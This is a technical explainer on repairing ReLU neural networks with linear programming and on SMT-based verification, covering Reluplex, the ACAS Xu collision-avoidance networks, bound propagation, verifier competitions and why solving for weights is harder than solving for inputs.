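# Repairing errors in ReLU networks with linear programming and SMT-based verification

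## ReLU networks, output specifications and linear programs

Neural network repair means changing the weights of a trained network to correct specific known errors. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and even a compact image classifier can have several hundred thousand of them. Many repair methods are heuristic, meaning that an engineer adjusts some weights and then tests whether the errors are gone. In provable repair, the engineer writes the required outputs as mathematical constraints, treats the weights as unknowns, and runs a solver. The solver either finds weights that meet every constraint or proves that no permitted change can meet them all.

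Researchers have used two kinds of solver to repair networks. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) adapts tools from neural network verification, a field that relies heavily on SMT solvers, which decide whether a logical combination of constraints has a solution. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) shows how to repair one layer of a slightly altered kind of network by linear programming, which is a far easier problem. Both approaches need the same few definitions.

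### Networks and their linear regions

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers, with no loops. Each unit multiplies the values from the preceding layer by its weights, adds up the products, and adds its own constant, the bias. A function of this form is affine. Composing affine functions only gives another affine function, so units in the hidden layers, those between input and output, also apply a nonlinear activation function to their sums. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x). It passes a positive input unchanged and outputs zero for a negative one, so Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes it as something that turns on or off.

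In matrix form, write Vᵢ for the list of values in layer i, Wᵢ for the table of weights leading into that layer and Bᵢ for its biases. Then each hidden layer computes

Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ),

with the ReLU acting on each entry separately. The output layer usually has no ReLU, so its values are simply Vₙ = WₙVₙ₋₁ + Bₙ.

Sotoudeh and Thakur explain their method on a network small enough to work out by hand. It has one input x, three hidden units and one output:

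h₁ = ReLU(−x), h₂ = ReLU(x), h₃ = ReLU(x − 1)

N(x) = −h₁ − h₂ + h₃

At x = 0.5, the first and third units each receive −0.5 and output zero, while the second outputs 0.5, so N(0.5) = −0.5. At x = 1, the second unit outputs 1 and the others output zero, so N(1) = −1. At x = 1.5, the second unit outputs 1.5 and the third outputs 0.5, so N(1.5) = −1.5 + 0.5 = −1.

The activation pattern of an input specifies which ReLUs are on and which are off for that input. If we fix the pattern, we can delete the units that are off and remove the ReLU from the units that are on, which leaves an affine function. A linear region is a set of inputs that share a pattern, so the network computes one affine function on each region. The small network has three linear regions on the interval from −1 to 2.

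| Linear region | Units that are on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0] | h₁ | N(x) = x |
| [0, 1] | h₂ | N(x) = −x |
| [1, 2] | h₂ and h₃ | N(x) = −1 |

Neighbouring regions meet at a border point, where a unit receives exactly zero and it makes no difference whether one counts it as on or off. The graph of N is thus an unbroken line with bends at 0 and at 1. With more inputs the picture is the same, except that the regions are polytopes: flat-sided convex bodies, which are intervals in one dimension and polygons in two. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points.)

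### Writing down what the output should be

For most of the tasks that people give to neural networks, nobody can write a complete specification. Albarghouthi points out that there is no mathematical definition of recognising a cat correctly, and that this is the very reason for training a network to do it. What an engineer can write down is a requirement on selected inputs. Repair by linear programming needs that requirement in the form

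A N(x) ≤ b,

where A is a matrix and b a list of numbers. Each row of A, together with the matching entry of b, is one linear inequality on the outputs, and all of them must hold at once.

A point specification is a finite list of inputs, each with its own A and b. For the small network, Sotoudeh and Thakur ask for a repaired network N′ with −1 ≤ N′(0.5) ≤ −0.8 and −0.2 ≤ N′(1.5) ≤ 0. Negating both sides of a lower bound turns it into an upper bound, so the first requirement becomes the two rows N′(0.5) ≤ −0.8 and −N′(0.5) ≤ 1. In matrix form, A is the column (1, −1) and b is (−0.8, 1). For the second input, A is the same and b is (0, 0.2). The original network fails on both inputs. Its output at 0.5 is −0.5, which is too high, and its output at 1.5 is −1, which is too low.

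Classifiers fit the same form. A classifier outputs one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. With three classes, "class 1 scores highest" means that y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0 and y₃ − y₁ ≤ 0, so A has the rows (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1). With k classes there are k − 1 such rows. These inequalities still permit ties, and a linear program cannot use strict inequalities to exclude them, so in practice one replaces the zeros on the right with a small negative number −m, which requires a margin. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, a repair method for language classifiers, define the margin as the score of the target class minus the score of its strongest rival. When class 1 is the target, this margin is at least m exactly when y_j − y₁ ≤ −m for every rival j.

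No choice of A and b can express the specification "class 1 or class 2 scores highest", because the solutions of a system of linear inequalities always form a convex set, and the scores that meet this specification do not. Class 1 scores highest in (1, 0, 0.8) and class 2 in (0, 1, 0.8), but class 3 scores highest at their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 0.8). The midpoint satisfies any system of linear inequalities that the first two points satisfy, even though it violates the specification.

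Sotoudeh and Thakur ran into this problem with a network for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks choose among five advisories, because one of its safety properties allows either of two. At each point they constrained, they required whichever of the two advisories the faulty network already scored higher. Any network that meets this stricter requirement also meets the original property, but a solver may find no solution to the stricter requirement even when the original property can be met. Trying every combination of choices would avoid this, but with n points that means up to 2ⁿ separate problems.

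A polytope specification requires the network's output to satisfy given inequalities at every point of one or more bounded convex regions of the input space. An example for the small network is −0.8 ≤ N′(x) ≤ −0.4 for all x between 0.5 and 1.5. The original network satisfies this from x = 0.5 to x = 0.8 and violates it over the rest of the interval, so a check that only sampled points below 0.8 would miss the fault. In image recognition, the region might be the line segment from a clean picture of a digit to a foggy version of it. Each point on the segment is the digit under some amount of fog, and the specification requires the network to label every one correctly.

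### Linear programs and the size of a change

A linear program (LP) is the problem of finding a list of numbers z that minimizes a linear objective c·z while satisfying A z ≤ b. Each inequality cuts away half of the space, leaving a convex set with flat sides. If that set is bounded and not empty, the objective reaches its minimum at one of the corners. Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that LPs can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Commercial solvers such as Gurobi handle very large LPs. If the constraints contradict each other, the solver reports that no solution exists, which amounts to a proof.

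In repair, the unknowns are the changes to the weights, Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on, and the natural objective is to keep them small. Two convenient measures of their size are the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L-infinity norm, which is the largest absolute change. Goldberger and colleagues illustrate both with two versions of an eight-weight network. The weights differ by 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the L1 distance is 4 and the L-infinity distance is 1.

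An absolute value is not linear, since its graph has a bend at zero, but auxiliary variables get round this. For the L1 norm, give each change Δₖ a companion tₖ, add the constraints

Δₖ ≤ tₖ and −Δₖ ≤ tₖ,

and minimise t₁ + t₂ + … . The two constraints together force tₖ to be at least |Δₖ|, and minimising the sum pushes it down until it equals |Δₖ|. The price is one extra variable and two extra inequalities per weight. For the L-infinity norm a single t serves all the weights: require Δₖ ≤ t and −Δₖ ≤ t for every k, and minimise t.

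Minimising the L1 norm of the weight changes tends to alter few weights, while minimising the L-infinity norm tends to alter many weights slightly. Neither is better in general. Suppose that the only constraint is Δ₁ + 2Δ₂ ≥ 2. The L1 solution is Δ₁ = 0 and Δ₂ = 1, a total change of 1, because Δ₂ has twice the effect of Δ₁ on the constraint. The L-infinity solution is Δ₁ = Δ₂ = 2/3, which reduces the largest change from 1 to 2/3 but raises the total to 4/3.

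### The repair problem

Repairing a network N that violates a specification means finding a network N′ that satisfies it. A minimal repair changes the weights as little as possible, as measured in a chosen norm. A single-layer repair changes the weights of only one layer. The specification is linear in the outputs, but an LP also requires the outputs to be affine in the unknown weight changes, and in a ReLU network they generally are not. Much of the research on provable repair deals with this mismatch.

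Sotoudeh and Thakur list four aims for repair: the repaired network should be correct on the inputs listed in the specification, be correct on similar inputs, and behave as before on dissimilar ones, and the repair should be fast to compute. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a network reads a foggy handwritten 7 as a 5. A repair should guarantee the right answer for that image. It should preferably also correct a foggy 9 misread as an 8, and it should not change the answer for a 2 that the network already read correctly.

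A solver can enforce the first aim as a constraint. The second and third concern unlisted inputs, so researchers can only measure them on test sets. Tao and colleagues define generalisation as the rise in accuracy on a set of other inputs that resemble the repaired ones. Drawdown is the fall in accuracy on a set that represents what the network had learned before the repair. A network whose accuracy on this second set falls from 96% to 93% has a drawdown of three percentage points. Keeping the weight change small is an indirect way to limit drawdown, but it guarantees nothing about any particular unlisted input.

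Drawdown can also understate the damage a repair does, because it is a difference between two averages. A repair that breaks ten test images and fixes ten others has a drawdown of zero. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) therefore also measures the chance that the new network errs on an input the old one got right. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes using a heuristic search to repair a Fujitsu network that sorts car images into seven classes. When the repair targeted partly hidden cars, overall accuracy did not fall, but the network misclassified some images it had previously classified correctly.

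The usual remedies for a faulty network are retraining and fine-tuning. Retraining adds the faulty inputs, with their correct answers, to the original data and trains again. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and continues training on a smaller set collected around the faults. Both use gradient descent, which makes many small weight changes to lower the loss, a measure of error over the whole training set. The loss can fall while a particular input stays wrong, so neither method guarantees that the faulty inputs will be corrected. Nakagawa and colleagues observe that retraining does not always remove the defect that prompted it. A polytope specification is even harder to guarantee, because the region contains infinitely many points and both methods accept only finitely many examples.

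Correcting the listed inputs does not guarantee the second and third aims either. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned a full layer of a language classifier until it classified every input in the repair set correctly, but of all the methods they compared, this one generalised worst to unseen attacks. The third aim suffers because correcting one input changes weights that other inputs also depend on, and a small fine-tuning set has few examples to keep the outputs for those inputs from changing.

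Retraining is still useful. You et al. compared 16 ways of fixing a model under the same conditions, and those that retrain or fine-tune the whole model improved correctness the most. No method fixed the model best while also improving accuracy and preserving robustness, fairness and compatibility with the old model. *RepTran* (2026), which presents a repair method for transformers, treats retraining and repair as complementary. It considers full retraining suited to general improvement when time and data are plentiful, and repair suited to controlled changes when they are limited.

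Retraining a network from scratch is often impractical. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that training even SqueezeNet, a modest-sized image classifier, takes days or weeks, and that the original data may be private, deleted or lost. Fine-tuning avoids both problems but depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. When a run fails, the engineer cannot tell whether no good set of weights exists or whether another learning rate would have found one.

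## How SMT solvers verify a ReLU network

Goldberger and colleagues built their repair method on verification tools, which check whether a network can fail but don't change its weights. A verification query consists of linear constraints on the input and linear constraints on the output, where the output constraints describe a violation of the desired property. The solver searches for an input that satisfies both. If it finds one, the query is satisfiable and the input is a counterexample, which can be checked by running the network on it. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the query is unsatisfiable, and the desired property holds at every point of the input region, including points that were never tested.

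For example, a polytope specification might require the small network N(x) = −h₁ − h₂ + h₃ to satisfy −0.8 ≤ N(x) ≤ −0.4 for x between 0.5 and 1.5. Verifying this takes two queries, one for each bound. The query N(x) < −0.8 is satisfiable, since N(1) = −1. The query N(x) > −0.4 is unsatisfiable, because N never rises above −0.5 on this interval. Proving that N stays this low requires some reasoning about the ReLUs.

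### Two linear cases for every ReLU

Write u for the sum that a unit receives and h for the value that it passes on. The constraint h = ReLU(u) is then a choice between two linear cases:

(u ≥ 0 and h = u) or (u ≤ 0 and h = 0).

The rest of the network is already linear. In the small network u₁ = −x, u₂ = x and u₃ = x − 1, and each weight is a known number multiplying a variable. (In repair the weights become variables too, and this no longer holds.)

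A general-purpose SMT solver uses two components on such a formula. One picks a case for each ReLU, and the other checks whether the resulting linear constraints are consistent. If they are not, the solver goes back and tries a different combination of cases. With n undecided ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is 8 for three ReLUs and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

The input constraints alone often determine whether some ReLUs are on or off. For x between 0.5 and 1.5, u₁ lies between −1.5 and −0.5, so the first unit is off. The second is on, because u₂ is at least 0.5. Only u₃, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, can have either sign, so there are two cases to check instead of eight. If the third unit is on, then N(x) = −1. If it is off, then x is at most 1 and N(x) = −x, which is at most −0.5. Neither case allows an output above −0.4, so the query is unsatisfiable.

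### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) puts off the choice between the two cases for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex gives every variable a provisional value and then corrects violated constraints one at a time. Each correction may break other constraints, which simplex corrects later. Reluplex treats ReLUs the same way. For example, it can temporarily allow a unit to have input u = 0 and output h = 0.5, although ReLU(0) = 0, and correct the mismatch later.

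Katz and colleagues work through an example network with one input and two hidden units, where u₁ = x, u₂ = −x and the output is y = h₁ + h₂. The solver searches for an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output between 0.5 and 1. It starts with all variables set to zero.

| Change | x | u₁ | h₁ | u₂ | h₂ | y | Still violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y ≥ 0.5 |
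| Raise y, and h₁ with it | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | h₁ = ReLU(u₁) |
| Raise u₁ to match h₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | u₁ = x |
| Raise x to match u₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | u₂ = −x |
| Lower u₂ to match x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The query is satisfiable with x = 0.5, and the solver found this without having to assume that any ReLU was on or off. Simplex solves its equations for some of the variables and can adjust only the others directly, so producing a row sometimes requires rearranging an equation first, a step called a pivot.

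Corrections of this kind can find a solution, but on their own they may repeat forever when none exists. Reluplex therefore also tightens bounds. When an equation expresses one variable in terms of others, the limits on those others give a lower and an upper limit for it. In the query N(x) > −0.4, rearranging the output equation gives h₃ = N + h₁ + h₂. Since h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at least 0.5, h₃ must exceed 0.1. A ReLU with a positive output is on, so h₃ = x − 1, and N = −x + (x − 1) = −1. This contradicts N > −0.4, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" without examining two cases separately.

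The solver splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only as a last resort. Suppose the example network has a second input and four hidden units that receive x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, and y is again the sum of their outputs. The solver must decide whether y can reach 2.5 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Each unit outputs something between 0 and 2, so the bounds allow a sum as high as 8, and bound tightening doesn't lower it. The solver therefore has to split. If the first unit is on, then x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, which turns the second unit off. If the third is also on, the fourth is off, and the output is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. The remaining combinations give 2x₂, −2x₂ and −2x₁, which are also at most 2, so y cannot reach 2.5. This takes four cases, although four ReLUs have sixteen on/off combinations.

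In their experiments, Katz and colleagues let Reluplex correct a ReLU five times before splitting on it. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for bound tightening to settle the rest. The solver can also use contradictory bounds to determine which splits to undo. If it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it can undo the last three at once without exploring their alternatives.

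Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would make it at least ten times slower. It checks the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots and recomputes its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the result but don't guarantee it.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is meant for unmanned aircraft and chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Its developers had stored the decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine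 values). Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues first tried existing solvers on eight easy queries about two of these networks, with a limit of four hours per query. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none of them, and Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Gurobi, which encodes each ReLU with a pair of 0/1 variables, solved three within about a second and ran out of time on the other five. According to its logs, it timed out whenever it had to split a query into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 2 to 93 seconds each.

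They then tested ten properties that matter for safe operation.

| Property | Outcome | Hours in total | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for clear of conflict stays below a threshold | holds on 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 110 | 1,522,384 |
| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict never scores worst | violated on 35 networks, holds on 1 | 23 | 372,903 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | holds on 42 | 7.8 | 52,080 |
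| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never clear of conflict | holds on 42 | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | holds on 1 | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: clear of conflict | holds on 1 | 50 | 548,496 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | timeout on 1 | – | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | violated on 1 | 11 | 116,697 |
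| 9. Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | holds on 1 | 28 | 227,002 |
| 10. Intruder far away, in another network: clear of conflict | holds on 1 | 5.5 | 88,520 |

Katz and colleagues report that the 35 violations of property 2 were later judged acceptable, which means the property was at fault. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so they can rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the other aircraft is far away.

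Checking property 8 revealed a real fault in the network N₂,₉, which is used when the previous advisory was weak left and the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for 100 seconds. In the region tested, the other aircraft is behind and flying in nearly the same direction. There is no reason for a new turn with that much time left, but Reluplex found an input for which the network recommends one. The lookup table gives a different advisory for this input. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy of this kind, and the plan was to correct it by retraining.

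"Clear of conflict or weak left" is an either-or requirement, which hinders repair by linear programming. It hardly hinders verification, because a verifier searches for a violation of the property. The property fails exactly when one of the other three advisories scores lower than both permitted ones. Each of these three cases is a pair of linear inequalities, so three ordinary queries cover every possible failure.

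The size of the input region has a large effect on verification time, because a larger region leaves more ReLUs undecided. Katz and colleagues also checked whether small changes to an input could alter the advisory. For one test input, it took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in each coordinate could do so. For changes of up to 0.1, the proof took 14,560 seconds, or about four hours.

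### Why no method is fast on every network

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Solutions to problems in the class NP can be checked in polynomial time. For verification, it is enough to check an activation pattern, because fixing the state of every ReLU leaves only a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for all of them, but nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists.

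To show that verification is this hard, Katz and colleagues translate the logic problem 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The expression

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. For "not b", replace b by 1 − b. The network adds up the results for all clauses, and the query asks whether the sum can equal the number of clauses. A verifier that answers this has solved the formula.

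The inputs of a network are real numbers, so the translation also has to rule out fractions. The constraint that Katz and colleagues propose does not work as printed. It requires ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, for a tiny ε, but this sum is zero for every x in the middle of the interval from 0 to 1, so fractions still satisfy it. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero does work, because on that interval the expression is zero only at 0 (false) and 1 (true).

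NP-completeness concerns the worst case and does not imply that a solver must try all 2ⁿ combinations. One benchmark in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, consists of 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, translated into networks in much this way. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, three of the seven tools solved all 100, and the weakest solved ten.

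### Bound propagation and the current state of verifiers

The ACAS Xu properties are now a routine test. VNN-COMP 2025 included 186 of these queries, with properties 1 to 4 extended to all 45 networks, and allowed 116 seconds for each. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum, answered all 186, finding that the property holds in 139 and fails in 47. Hardware accounts for part of the gain over 2017, since the competition's machines have up to 64 processor cores or a graphics processor (GPU). The algorithms have also changed, and Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on bound propagation with branch-and-bound, running on GPUs.

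Bound propagation computes limits on each unit's output over the input region, layer by layer. The crudest version uses plain intervals. In the small network, for x between 0.5 and 1.5, h₂ lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and h₃ between 0 and 0.5. Since N = −h₂ + h₃ on this interval, N is at most −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. This bound is too loose to rule out N > −0.4, because the calculation bounds h₂ and h₃ separately even though both depend on the same x.

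Linear bound propagation keeps track of this dependence. It replaces each undecided ReLU by straight lines above and below its graph. For u₃ between −0.5 and 0.5, the upper line is (u₃ + 0.5)/2. Substituting u₃ = x − 1 gives

N(x) ≤ −x + (x − 0.5)/2 = −0.5x − 0.25,

which is at most −0.5 on the interval. So N(x) > −0.4 is impossible, and the proof needed neither simplex nor a split.

On larger networks, the lines are often too loose to prove the property. Branch-and-bound then splits the problem in two, either by dividing the input region or by assuming that a ReLU is on in one half and off in the other. It computes new bounds for both parts, discards any part where the bounds prove the property, and splits the rest again. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang et al., 2021) built the assumptions about individual ReLUs into the bound calculation, and α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2021 competition, was built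 on this algorithm. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al.), a later addition to the tool, uses linear constraints to remove parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a counterexample.

Reluplex and bound propagation both split on ReLUs, and both can take exponential time. Between splits, Reluplex searches for exact values for all the variables through a series of pivots. Bound propagation only tries to show that no solution exists, so tools usually pair it with a separate search for counterexamples. Its bounds are looser than those from a linear program and may therefore require more splits, but they are fast to compute because the work is mostly matrix multiplication and a GPU can process a large batch of subproblems at once.

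The two are no longer clearly separate. Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex by largely the same research group. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that replaces Reluplex with DeepSoI as the default procedure. DeepSoI adds up the amounts by which the current values violate the ReLU constraints and tries to reduce this total to zero, which would give a solution. If it gets stuck, it splits on the ReLU with the largest effect on the total. Marabou also runs linear bound propagation at each new search state. It can produce a certificate for an "unsatisfiable" answer, which a separate checker then confirms, addressing the worry about rounding errors in Reluplex. Marabou came second in the 2023 competition, ahead of every other tool that didn't use a GPU. It is not among the ranked tools of 2025 or 2026.

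Among the top verifiers, NeuralSAT still has the architecture of an SMT solver, including learning from contradictions, but it uses bounds on the network to rule out cases. It came second in VNN-COMP 2025 with 1,430 of a possible 1,600 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 1,567, and fourth in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) again lists α,β-CROWN first, followed by the newcomer Vibecheck and then PyRAT. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. It combines bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs.

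Larger networks remain difficult to verify. One benchmark in 2025 tested whether verifiers could determine if slight changes to an image would alter the output of two classifiers with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, excluded images that simple bound propagation could settle. With 100 seconds per query, the team's tool answered 129 of the 200 queries.

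Rounding still causes disputes. The organisers of the 2025 competition found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but satisfied it on another. For 2026 they chose a reference version of the software that runs the networks. A counterexample now overturns another tool's proof only if its input meets the constraints exactly and its output, as computed by the reference software, violates the property with no tolerance. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns its points, but the other tool's proof stands.

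## Why solving for weights is harder than solving for inputs

A verifier searches for an input to a network whose weights are fixed, while point repair searches for weights given a fixed list of inputs. For a single affine unit, both problems are linear, because the unit multiplies weights by inputs and one of the two is known. With several layers, repair becomes harder because unknown weights in different layers multiply each other, which unknown inputs never do. Even if the solver may change only one layer, it usually has to handle a separate set of undecided ReLUs for every input on the list.

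### Products of unknown weights

Goldberger and colleagues illustrate the products with a network that has two inputs, two hidden ReLUs and two outputs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

y₁ = h₁ − h₂, y₂ = −h₁ + h₂

On the input (3, 4) the hidden units receive −5 and 2, so they output 0 and 2. The scores are y₁ = −2 and y₂ = 2, and the network picks class 2. Suppose that class 1 is correct, so that a repair has to achieve y₁ ≥ y₂ (allowing ties, to keep the numbers simple). Adding an unknown change to each of the eight weights gives

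h₁ = ReLU(3(1 + w₁) + 4(−2 + w₃)) = ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5)

h₂ = ReLU(3(2 + w₂) + 4(−1 + w₄)) = ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2)

y₁ = (1 + w₅)h₁ + (−1 + w₇)h₂

y₂ = (−1 + w₆)h₁ + (1 + w₈)h₂.

As long as the first hidden unit stays off and the second stays on, the first score is

y₁ = (−1 + w₇)(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2) = −2 − 3w₂ − 4w₄ + 2w₇ + 3w₂w₇ + 4w₄w₇.

The last two terms are products of unknowns. A deeper network has longer products, with up to one unknown from each layer. If the weights were fixed and the input unknown, the same score would be −2x₁ + x₂, which is linear.

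A linear program needs a convex set of solutions, and these products make the set of repairs non-convex. Setting w₇ = 1 and w₈ = −1 repairs the network because both scores become 0. Setting w₂ = w₄ = −2/7 also repairs it, because the sum entering the second hidden unit falls to zero and both scores are again 0. Halfway between the two repairs, w₂ = w₄ = −1/7, w₇ = 1/2 and w₈ = −1/2. The second hidden unit then outputs 1, the scores are −0.5 and 0.5, and the network still picks class 2. No ReLU switches between the two repairs (the second unit only reaches zero at one end), so the non-convexity comes from the products alone.

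An SMT solver can accept such constraints, but it has to use nonlinear real arithmetic. Cohen and Stricman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, note that the core algorithm in Z3's nonlinear solver can take time doubly exponential in the number of variables, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially.

Results on training show how much of the difficulty comes from the products. For a network with one hidden layer and a single output, *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2020) notes that the size of an output weight can be moved into the hidden layer, since 3·ReLU(u) = ReLU(3u). This removes the products, because only the signs of the output weights still matter. Deciding whether some weights fit a list of examples is NP-complete in this case, as verification is. With two outputs, each hidden unit has two output weights,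 and rescaling can remove only one of them. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) proves that the second output makes the problem complete for the class ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals. A typical problem in this class is to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The class contains NP and is widely believed to be larger. Highly optimised solvers handle many NP-complete problems well in practice, but Bertschinger and colleagues know of no comparable general-purpose tools for ∃ℝ-complete ones. They also show that some lists of whole-number examples can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights.

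Fitting a list of examples is the same problem as repairing all the weights at once with no limit on the size of the change, so these results apply to repair too. But they matter less for a typical repair. A network with more hidden units than listed inputs can always fit the examples exactly, as long as no input appears twice with different outputs, so the remaining question is whether a small change is enough. A repair specification also usually allows some slack around the required outputs, so it rarely requires irrational weights.

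Removing the ReLUs would not eliminate the products. With fixed weights, verifying a network without ReLUs is only a linear program. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proved that the problem becomes ∃ℝ-complete once each weight may vary within a given interval, even a very narrow one. In the hard cases that the proof constructs, the input is a single known point, so they are also repair problems with one listed input and a limit on each weight. The proof needs the network to use some weights in two places, as convolutional layers do. Whether the result holds when every weight is used only once is an open question.

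### Coupling

Changing only one layer avoids the products. If w₅ to w₈ are zero in the example above, the scores contain only sums of the remaining unknowns inside the two ReLUs. But a weight in a ReLU network still determines both the affine functions and the borders of the regions where they apply, a difficulty that Sotoudeh and Thakur call coupling.

Their running example, N(x) = −h₁ − h₂ + h₃, shows both effects. Raising the weight on x in h₃ = ReLU(x − 1) from 1 to 2 gives h₃ = ReLU(2x − 1). In the last linear region, where h₂ and h₃ are on, the output changes from the constant −1 to −x + (2x − 1) = x − 1. The region also grows, starting at x = 0.5, where 2x − 1 reaches zero, instead of at x = 1. Inputs between 0.5 and 1 are therefore in a different region, even though their values are the same.

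We fix x at 0.75, one of these inputs, and let the weight w vary. The third hidden unit receives 0.75w − 1, so the output is −0.75 + ReLU(0.75w − 1).

| Weight w | Sum entering h₃ | Output at x = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 4/3 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 5/3 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 7/3 | 0.75 | 0 |

As w increases, the output for the input 0.75 stays at −0.75 until w = 4/3, then follows the line 0.75w − 1.75. The output is continuous, but its slope changes abruptly from 0 to 0.75. At the original weight, w = 1, the slope is 0, so small changes to w do not affect the output. A linear program built from that slope would predict that larger changes have no effect either, which is wrong for any w above 4/3.

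The kink is in a different place for each input. For a positive input x, the third unit switches on at w = 1/x, which is 2/3 for x = 1.5 and 2 for x = 0.5. A specification that lists 0.5, 0.75 and 1.5 divides the possible values of this one weight into four intervals, and the three outputs depend on w differently in each.

With several unknown weights, the kinks can make the set of repairs non-convex even when there are no products. In the network of Goldberger and colleagues, with the output weights fixed, class 1 wins or ties on the input (3, 4) exactly when h₁ ≥ h₂, which means

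ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5) ≥ ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2).

One repair is again w₂ = w₄ = −2/7, which makes the second unit output 0. Another is w₁ = w₃ = 1, which raises the first unit's output to 2, equal to the second's. Halfway between these repairs, w₁ = w₃ = 1/2 and w₂ = w₄ = −1/7. The first unit then receives −1.5 and outputs 0, while the second outputs 1, so the midpoint is not a repair.

Splitting the problem into cases avoids this. If both units are off, the requirement holds automatically. If both are on, it becomes 3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5 ≥ 3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2. Each case is a set of linear inequalities that a linear program can handle, but the union of their solution sets is not convex, so the solver has to check each case separately.

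The number of possible splits grows with the number of inputs to correct. A verification query has one unknown input and therefore one state for each ReLU. In repair, the same ReLU may be on for one listed input and off for another, so each input needs its own copy of every ReLU that the changed weights can affect. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so changing its first layer to correct 100 inputs leaves up to 30,000 on/off states to decide. Changing a later layer leaves fewer, because the ReLUs before it keep their states.

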